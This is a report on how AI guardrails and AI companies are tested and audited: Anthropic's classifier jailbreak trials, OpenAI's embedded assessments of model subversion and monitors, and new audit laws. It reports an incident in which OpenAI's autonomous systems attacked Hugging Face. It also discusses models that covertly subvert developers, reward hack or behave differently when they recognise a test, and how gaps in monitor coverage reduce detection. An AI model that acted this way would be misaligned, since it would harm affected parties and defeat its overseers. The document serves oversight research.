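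Palo Alto Networks benefits if the platforms' own filters look inadequate, and its Unit 42 researchers didn't include any of the company's products in the comparison. Six months after the tests, the company's sales post *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) argued that relying on guardrails alone "creates a false sense of security". The study's results are more mixed. With the input filters turned off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 harmful prompts. That left 14 for the output filters, which stopped 9, 13 and 8 on Platforms 1, 2 and 3. Platform 2 therefore gave one harmful answer in 123 attempts, even without its input filter. The tests used published, single-message attacks, and a determined attacker would do better, but the figures don't show that a business on Platform 2 needs to buy another product.

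### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the best-documented filters that an AI company has built for its own chatbot. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic has a language model write many examples of both kinds, then trains classifiers on them. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the chatbot wrote it.

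Anthropic's 2025 paper on the classifiers reports two main tests. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the system, with rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In the second, Anthropic used 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased refusals in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computing use by 23.7%.

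Anthropic's two results describe different versions of its filter. The version that survived 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built an improved version, which rarely refused harmless requests in the second test.

In February 2025, Anthropic put the improved version online and invited the public to break it. Of the about 340 people who took part over a week, four got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge supplied evidence that the paper lacked, because human attackers tested a version that was practical to deploy. It also shows why a long test with no successful attack doesn't prove that nobody can break the next version.

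Anthropic announced the next generation in January 2026. It merged the two classifiers and added a probe that sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic and added about 1% to computing costs. Red-teamers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts.

Outsiders can check parts of this account by attacking the public chatbot, within its terms of service, or by applying to join the bounty programme. They can't check the 0.05% refusal rate, because only Anthropic has its users' messages. The 266 harmless prompts that the classifiers blocked in BELLS-O came from tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection, so they don't contradict a low refusal rate in ordinary use.

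### What vendors can test better

Anthropic's refusal rate on real traffic is more useful to its customers than a rate on prompts that a researcher invented. A vendor that measures false positives on its own traffic avoids the gap that Tehabsim and colleagues found between curated and real prompts.

Vendors are also better able to test the most dangerous subjects. Few outside researchers have the expertise and facilities to write detailed questions about chemical weapons, recognise correct answers and keep both secure.

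A vendor's engineers also know how the parts of a system work together. They can switch off a classifier or lower its threshold and see which layer then catches the attack. They can test a fix within hours of finding a new jailbreak, whereas an outside evaluation may take weeks to arrange. Deployers would be worse off if vendors stopped testing their own systems and waited for independent tests.

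These advantages are good reasons for vendors to run their own tests, but they justify much less secrecy than vendors often want. A vendor can protect users' messages and dangerous questions while publishing the number of attempts, the share of harmless requests blocked and the version tested, none of which would show an attacker how to get past the filter.

### What antivirus testing can teach

Antivirus companies have paid laboratories to test their products for many years, and the better laboratories have developed ways to limit the sponsor's influence. In 2023, the security company iboss commissioned the German laboratory AV-TEST to test its web filter. According to AV-TEST, iboss supplied none of the samples and did not know the samples or the method in advance. AV-TEST checked that the malicious links were recent and active, then tested the filter on 3,578 malicious samples and 3,185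 harmless cases. It tested again 48 hours later to see how detection had changed. AV-TEST named the sponsor at the top of its summary and offered the full report for download.

Another laboratory, AV-Comparatives, also labels commissioned reports, marking them in its *Single Product Tests and Reviews* list with "Commissioned by" and the sponsor's name. At least three vendors supported its November 2025 phishing test, but *Anti-Phishing Comparative Test (Nov-2025)* states that the laboratory chose the dates and told nobody in advance. This prevents a vendor from making its product stricter only while the test runs. The same precaution would help with hosted guardrails.

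Bad results still go unpublished in antivirus testing. In a 2026 certification test, AV-Comparatives publicly listed only the products that passed and gave private feedback to the vendors of those that didn't. A buyer therefore can't tell whether an unlisted product failed or its vendor never entered it.

Guardrails are also harder to test than antivirus software. A laboratory can usually tell whether a file is malicious, and new samples appear every day. Whether a guardrail should block a question about medicines depends on the deployer's policy, so testers need to publish their labelling rules. Attackers can also reword a request many times in a few minutes, so blocking a large fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence that a guardrail works than blocking a large set of live malware is for an antivirus product.

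A test that a vendor pays for deserves substantial weight if it meets these conditions:

1. The report names the sponsor and explains what the sponsor paid for.
2. The laboratory chooses the attacks, and the vendor doesn't see them beforehand.
3. The laboratory also tests harmless requests, including some that resemble attacks, and reports the false-positive rate.
4. The laboratory tests the version and settings that customers get, on dates it doesn't announce.
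5. The report gives results for every category, along with the number of separate attacks behind them.
6. Skilled people spend a stated number of hours adapting their attacks to the product.
7. The laboratory announces the test before it starts, and the vendor can't stop publication of the result.

By AV-TEST's account, the commissioned iboss test met the first two. It met the third only in part, because AV-TEST describes its harmless cases as downloads of well-known applications and popular websites, not as items that resemble attacks. F5's public pages show that its test met part of the second, because SecureIQLab designed the test without F5, but they don't give enough information to judge most of the others. A buyer can ask F5 for the missing information, or ask SecureIQLab to run the same payloads and a set of harmless requests on a competing product.

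## Auditors working inside AI companies

Outsiders can't see how often a filter blocks innocent users in real traffic, or whether the vendor enforces its own rules for banning accounts. To find out, some auditors now place staff on the vendor's premises, with access to internal systems and records. This is called an embedded assessment. In exchange, the vendor usually gets a say in who the staff are, what they see and what they publish.

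In November 2026 OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers; Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal workings; METR; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

### Why some claims need inside access

Outside evaluators have mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of this approach. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so the model can do harm before anyone outside has tested it. Many risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently.

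Apollo cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose far too early in development for a test of the final model to have caught it. Apollo does embedded assessments, so it has an interest in this argument. But the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, because no test of ChatGPT's public filters could reveal what an unreleased model does on OpenAI's own computers.

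The guardrails in such cases are mostly monitors, which watch what AI agents do and alert staff or stop the agent. Suppose a company says its monitor catches 95% of forbidden actions by its own agents. An outsider with a copy of the monitor could check that figure on prepared examples. But if a tenth of the agents' runs bypass the monitor, and forbidden actions are equally common in all runs, the company catches only 85.5% of them. If half the forbidden actions happen in the unmonitored runs, it catches 47.5%. An auditor can find the unmonitored runs only by comparing the monitor's records with a complete list from another source, such as the company's records of computer use.

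### How much an audit can assure

Inside access can mean anything from a week with selected documents to permanent oversight. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time, and the auditors have to accept much of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, examine the organisation as well as its systems, and take fewer statements on trust. The higher levels move towards continuous checking, and an AAL-4 audit should remain reliable even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditors.

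Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for developers of the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need methods that don't exist yet. OpenAI's pilots look closest to AAL-1 because they are short, cover selected systems and let OpenAI decide about further access.

The levels describe how strong an audit is, but audits also differ in purpose. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions of third-party assessment:

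| Function | What the assessors do | Example for a guardrail | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Rerun the developer's tests, or review its methods and reasoning | Check whether the evidence supports a claim that training reduced harmful answers to an acceptable level | A review of documents shows the intended design, which may differ from what is in operation |
| Robustness | Test the claim with methods of their own | Attack the safeguards as a criminal might | The result depends on the assessors' skill, and few people have it |
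| Supplementation | Add expertise or staff to the developer's own testing | Design a test for a subject in which the developer lacks experts | It usually doesn't evaluate a safety claim at all |

A company can truthfully say that it works with outside experts even if they only supplement its staff. Their work may make the product safer, but it doesn't show the public whether the company's claims are true.

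### What each assessor is examining

OpenAI's first four assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to the announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. None is described as a test of the filters that ChatGPT's users encounter. The pilot assessments may show how well OpenAI restrains its own models, but deployers will learn little from them about how often those filters miss harmful requests.

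Transluce is reviewing tests that OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the aim is to understand how well those tests capture such behaviour. Transluce is mainly checking OpenAI's tests, although it can also use some of its own. If OpenAI's tests miss most deception, a good score on them is weak evidence that a model is honest.

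Apollo has the broadest assignment. It is to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim is about a guardrail, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if dangerous plans appear in that reasoning. Verifying the third claim requires records of what models did inside the company, so laboratory testing could not establish it.

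METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. It will see saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run, and can choose what to investigate within those limits. It is looking partly for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a new assessment of the company's monitors, which follows an earlier stress test and is the most direct test of a guardrail in the programme.

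Goodfire will analyse the computations inside OpenAI's models to help monitor training runs and find faults. That could improve safeguards directly, for instance by revealing a problem before it shows up in a model's answers. But the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though some findings will be published as it proceeds. Mowshowitz says it looks much like contract work. It is what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, so it shouldn't count as a fourth independent assessment of OpenAI's safety. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is unusual for a client to have tried to buy its auditor.

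### The terms

Transluce has published its terms in some detail. The table compares them with the other assessors' terms, which come from OpenAI, the assessors themselves or press reports.

| Term | Transluce | Other assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw written reasoning; selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents | Apollo: selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems. METR: models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run. Goodfire: the internal workings of models |
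| Length | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Apollo: four months, with a team of six |
| Payment | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer all outside assessors compensation, which they could decline |
| Staff approval | OpenAI must approve each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
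| Redaction | OpenAI sees the report first and can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | Apollo: OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Escalation | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly | OpenAI's protocols cover oversight and dispute resolution |
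| Publication | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models | Apollo: two public reports. Goodfire: findings as the work proceeds |

Transluce refused a fee, which removes one reason to please OpenAI. It still has an interest in being invited back, because both intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details. Apollo is in a similar position, having already worked with OpenAI on several studies of deceptive behaviour.

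Companies can have a legitimate reason to approve or reject an auditor's staff. OpenAI would be careless to give unreleased models to someone about to join a competitor. But the same power would let a company reject the auditor's most sceptical expert, and outsiders would have trouble telling the two cases apart. Auditors could reduce this risk by reporting how many of their nominees the company turned down and on what general grounds.

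The ban on publishing results from internal-only models affects the public more. Transluce can examine at least one such model but can publish results only about released ones. Yet Apollo's argument for embedded work rests largely on what models do before release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on the internal one, its public report could include only the favorable finding.

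The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent, will get the complete findings. A committee that knows about a serious weakness can press the company's managers to fix it, which may do more for safety than a public report. But the public has to trust the committee to act, and deployers can't use the unpublished findings to decide whether to buy the product.

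### From written approval to redaction

Assessors have more freedom under these terms than under the contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025, which let the company stop a report by withholding written approval. A right to request redactions is narrower because the company has to identify the material it wants removed, and the rest can still appear. Apollo's terms also limit the grounds for a request.

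The 2025 excerpts also made the contract's own terms confidential. An assessor bound by that clause couldn't freely tell readers what it had agreed to, although OpenAI chose to publish some of the terms itself. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ended after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is too late to help anyone decide whether to use a current model. By contrast, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot.

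Transluce's announcement says OpenAI has a right to "request" redactions and describes where disagreements go, but it doesn't say who makes the final decision. Every escalation step leads to someone at OpenAI or on its foundation's board. An outside arbitrator would make a disputed redaction easier for readers to accept.

OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the findings are published, according to principles it released in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal in computer security, and it makes sense for a vulnerability in a monitor. It makes less sense for a false claim in a company's safety report, because correcting the claim doesn't require secrecy and customers may be relying on it in the meantime.

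METR's *Frontier Risk Report* began as a private report for each company, and the companies approved any non-public facts it included. METR assessed companies rather than single models, and several took part, so readers could compare them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, which makes it harder for a company to invite auditors only when it expects good results.

### What employees can tell an auditor

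A company's documents rarely record everything its staff know. An engineer may know that a monitor was switched off for a week, or that the team stopped reading its alarms because most were false. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help auditors find their blind spots, and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

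Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with something embarrassing to report may not want the company to know about the conversation.

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three members of its safety team who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face incident. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the three published a letter responding to allegations about their firings, and that OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the firings, they may make other employees less willing to speak to an auditor when the company can observe them.

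Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. This rule is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an attestation makes the company answerable for what it says. But if an engineer tells Apollo about the week when the monitor was off, OpenAI declines to confirm it, and Apollo has no access to the monitor's logs, Apollo can't publish the fact. It can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions, but this is much less informative.

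### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic pledged first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed people in the field.

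The November pilots give assessors much more access than an ordinary customer gets, but less than an employee has. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. An employee who wonders why a test was dropped can search for the discussion or ask a colleague, but an embedded assessor has to know that the discussion exists, request it and wait for OpenAI to decide whether to share it.

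Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, calls the partners credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilots, but says they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat from the stronger promise but hopes the pilots will be a step towards it. Transluce's plan for "broader and deeper" access in 2027 gives that hope some support.

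Anthropic's record is harder to judge. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR reported that the findings prompted concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself. The assessment shows that an outsider has been able to publish a worrying conclusion about Anthropic, but not that evaluators there have the same access as employees, and it didn't test guardrails.

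### The dispute over Apollo's access

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give. Chen also said OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

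Both descriptions could be partly right. OpenAI's November announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages and listed the access for the first. OpenAI may have meant to start with one part of one model's training and add more later, but that would fall short of the announcement, which promised access to more than one model, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. Apollo also has only four months, and time spent negotiating leaves less for the work.

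The scope determines which of the four claims Apollo can assess. Good records from part of one model's training could show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether other parts did or whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. In a memo quoted by Faisal, Nightingale similarly concluded that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead anyway, presumably because partial access was better than none and might lead to more. Any auditor in this position risks letting the company take credit for an independent assessment whether or not the auditor can reach a conclusion.

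### Why companies limit the access

OpenAI points to the lack of standards for such work and defends the access it has given. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. Starting with a narrow assignment lets both sides find problems before the company exposes more of its systems.

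The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. It also wants assessors to prove, before receiving any information, that they can keep it secure. These are reasonable precautions against theft. An assessor who could read all of OpenAI's Slack would also see personal matters, legal advice and other companies' secrets, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

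It is hard to know before an audit begins what the auditor will need to see. An auditor checking whether a monitor covers all internal agents may not know which team runs an unmonitored one. If the company supplies only the records its own staff consider relevant, the auditor is likely to miss whatever the staff have overlooked. Companies could address this by letting auditors search a complete index of systems and documents, then request the contents of particular items. The company could still refuse a request, but the auditor would know which items it had withheld.

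### AEF-1 and the right to report a refusal

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has drawn up a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It covers evaluators' access, independence from the company and freedom to be open about their work. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot, and will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

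Auditors' reports of refused requests are more useful in a standard format. A single refusal is hard to interpret because the company may have a real security concern or may want to hide something. If several auditors report refusals in the same way, readers can see whether one company routinely withholds records that its competitors provide, and whether access improves from one assessment to the next.

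An audit can meet minimum conditions and still lack enough evidence for a particular claim. An auditor might have full editorial control and no financial ties to the company, yet see too few records to judge whether a monitor works. Readers therefore need to know which claims each refusal left untested, as in "We could not assess the monitor's coverage because OpenAI declined to provide a list of internal agents." They can't learn this from a count alone, such as "OpenAI declined five of our 20 requests."

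### Whether disclosure makes up for redaction

The right to describe restrictions works best when the company removes details but leaves the finding. Suppose an auditor plants 200 forbidden actions on a company's systems, and the monitor misses 30. If the company redacts the name of the system where most of the misses occurred, readers still learn that the monitor missed 15% of the actions. They can compare this with the company's claim and calculate a margin of error.

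If the company redacts the numbers, the auditor may still be able to write that the monitor performed worse than the company claimed. Readers then have to rely on the auditor's judgement because they cannot see the evidence. That may be acceptable when the auditor chose its own methods and the company could not change the conclusion. People place the same kind of trust in financial audits, where the accountants' working papers also stay private.

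An auditor's right to say that a restriction meaningfully affected its conclusions is least useful when the finding itself is withheld, as a result about one of OpenAI's internal-only models would be. Readers will know that the restriction mattered, but not in which direction. If auditors disclosed restrictions only when they had found something bad, readers could infer the bad finding, and companies would try to prevent the disclosure. Auditors should therefore list every restriction, so that readers know something is missing without getting a hint of what it is, even though the list can't replace the missing result.

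Publishing a verdict on each safety claim would preserve more of the information. Apollo Research already proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. Before the work starts, the auditor and the company could agree that the public report will mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined, and that the company can't redact those verdicts. The company could still keep the details of its systems confidential. For an unreleased model, the agreement could delay the verdicts until release, so that they would still be published if the public later uses the model.

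Apollo used its right to speak during the assessment when it complained in December. As a result, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, outsiders knew that the access was in dispute and which claims might go untested. Under the 2025 contract terms, Apollo might have needed permission to explain this. But Chen's reply shows that speaking up can strain the relationship an auditor relies on for further access, so an auditor with less money or a weaker reputation might keep quiet.

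An auditor who reports a company's refusal to provide evidence still doesn't have that evidence. In financial auditing, accountants who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, which can cause the audited company trouble with lenders, investors and regulators who expect one. An AI company that refuses an auditor's request mainly risks bad publicity. Deployers could give AI companies more reason to cooperate by asking for the auditor's list of refusals before signing a contract, and by treating any claim the auditor couldn't assess as unverified.

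## Laws, accords and accreditation for auditors

A law could require an AI company to hire an auditor, or penalise the company for withholding evidence from one. As of December 2026, most rules that mention outside auditors are voluntary or have not yet taken effect.

| Measure | What it provides for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator at each of six companies | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December |
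| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports, but no compulsory audit | In force |
| California's SB 813 | Voluntary assessments by recognised organisations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A compulsory annual audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| Virginia's HB 797 | A study of how to license auditors | Possible bill in early 2027 |
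| European Union's AI Act | Compulsory testing, with outside evaluators under a voluntary code | In force |

Most of these measures concern frontier models, meaning the largest and most capable ones. Almost none of them cover a company that sells only a small guard model, even if many businesses rely on it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

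1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

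The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

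Auditors hired on time may therefore start before the minimum standards exist, and the board committees may review compliance before they have any audit findings. An auditor who starts this early could suggest better standards, but would then have to judge a company against rules the auditor helped write.

The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". A company could meet either description without letting anyone attack its guardrails.

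Each company hires its own auditor, so it can negotiate the fee, the scope and the records the auditor sees. The commitments Mascellino describes include no public report or penalty. A bad result goes to the board committee, and the public may never hear of it.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, criticises the accord for not establishing who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, a firm audits safety controls that it helped to design. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules about who may do them, but readers can check whether the accord defines these terms, since it is two pages long.

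Without a definition, OpenAI has already been able to present its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, although Apollo, one of the assessors, had said that the terms fell below its standard for a credible evaluation.

### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), the law also protects whistleblowers, gives companies and the public a way to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and lets the attorney general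 seek civil penalties.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a report led by Scott Singer on putting California's SB 53 into practice. In it, Ziosi and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They see the law as a way to collect evidence for later laws, and argue that California needs to become better able to evaluate AI. At present officials can read a company's framework and wait for incident reports or whistleblowers, but no auditor has to compare the framework with what the company does.

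California has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. If a framework had to give a classifier's detection rate, false-positive rate and threshold, an outsider could test those figures and an employee could contradict them.

New York's amended RAISE Act is similar. Neither state requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

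### The Illinois audit

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt a frontier AI safety law. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds but adds a mandatory audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

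The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to report favorably. The audit provisions don't require a state official to approve the choice of auditor or the company to change auditors after a few years.

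The law is stronger than the accord on access. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To protect secrets, it can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and forbid notes or copies. An Illinois auditor could also ask to interview staff, but the provision does not mention interviews, and the company could argue that it only has to provide materials. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors need "access to people, primarily". He argues that an auditor with a million documents may get no more done than one with none.

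The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, explain the method and the kinds of information reviewed, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The company makes the redactions. It can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. But the audit provisions don't entitle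 officials to an unredacted copy.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Losing a customer who reads the report might cost the company more than the penalty.

### What a compliance audit tests

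The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complied with the Act, including with the framework the company wrote for itself. If that framework promises to red-team the company's biology filter every six months and fix serious weaknesses within 30 days, the auditor can examine the dates of the tests and repairs. The company may have kept its promise even if its red team was unskilled and found nothing. Another company with a better filter would have a deviation in its report if it promised monthly tests and missed one.

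The law also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed certain serious acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Even thousands of failures by a filter against self-harm or ordinary fraud could fall outside this definition.

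The closest thing in the Act to a test of guardrail claims is its ban on false statements. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or its compliance with its framework. Because the ban is in the section that the auditor has to check, an auditor could compare a published claim of 95% detection with the company's own test records. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A vague claim is safer for a company than a precise one, but outside testers need precise claims.

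Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the audit as part of a move from disclosure to independent verification. This fairly describes SB 315's direction, although the first audits are more than a year away.

Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent incident reporting and audits, and developers could follow it in place of much of the state procedure. A developer that chose to do so would violate Illinois law if it then broke the federal standard, so even voluntary federal guidance could become legally binding. The current White House accord is a poor candidate because it does not specify what its audits must cover.

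### Registering and licensing auditors

California and Virginia have both addressed AI auditors themselves. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed two California bills on the subject on 9 September 2026. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations", which AI companies can choose whether to use. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee requirements that these organisations have suitable expertise, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies they assess.

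The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* that only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit. Members of its staff testified at hearings on the California measures and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill. The effect on open testing will depend on what counts as an audit. Registration is a small burden for a firm that sells audits, but it would be harder for a university team that tests a chatbot uninvited, if the rule applied to it, especially if registration took months.

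An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a new state commission, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance, more advanced standards for safety, and procedures for suspending auditors or removing them from the register. The enacted law gives the work to an existing agency, which will consult working groups. Some power to remove auditors is worth having, because an auditor who could lose the right to work has a reason to be strict even when the client would prefer leniency.

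Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU requires testing by law but leaves most of the detail about outside testers to a voluntary code. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce the risks. Under the Act's timetable, the duties have applied since August 2025 and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models already on the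 market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can skip this testing if a model is similarly safe to one that has already passed an assessment, or if they search for an evaluator and can't find one. The company normally chooses and pays the evaluator, and the code calls for giving the evaluator enough access and time to do the work. The findings go into a report for the Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can leave out sensitive details.

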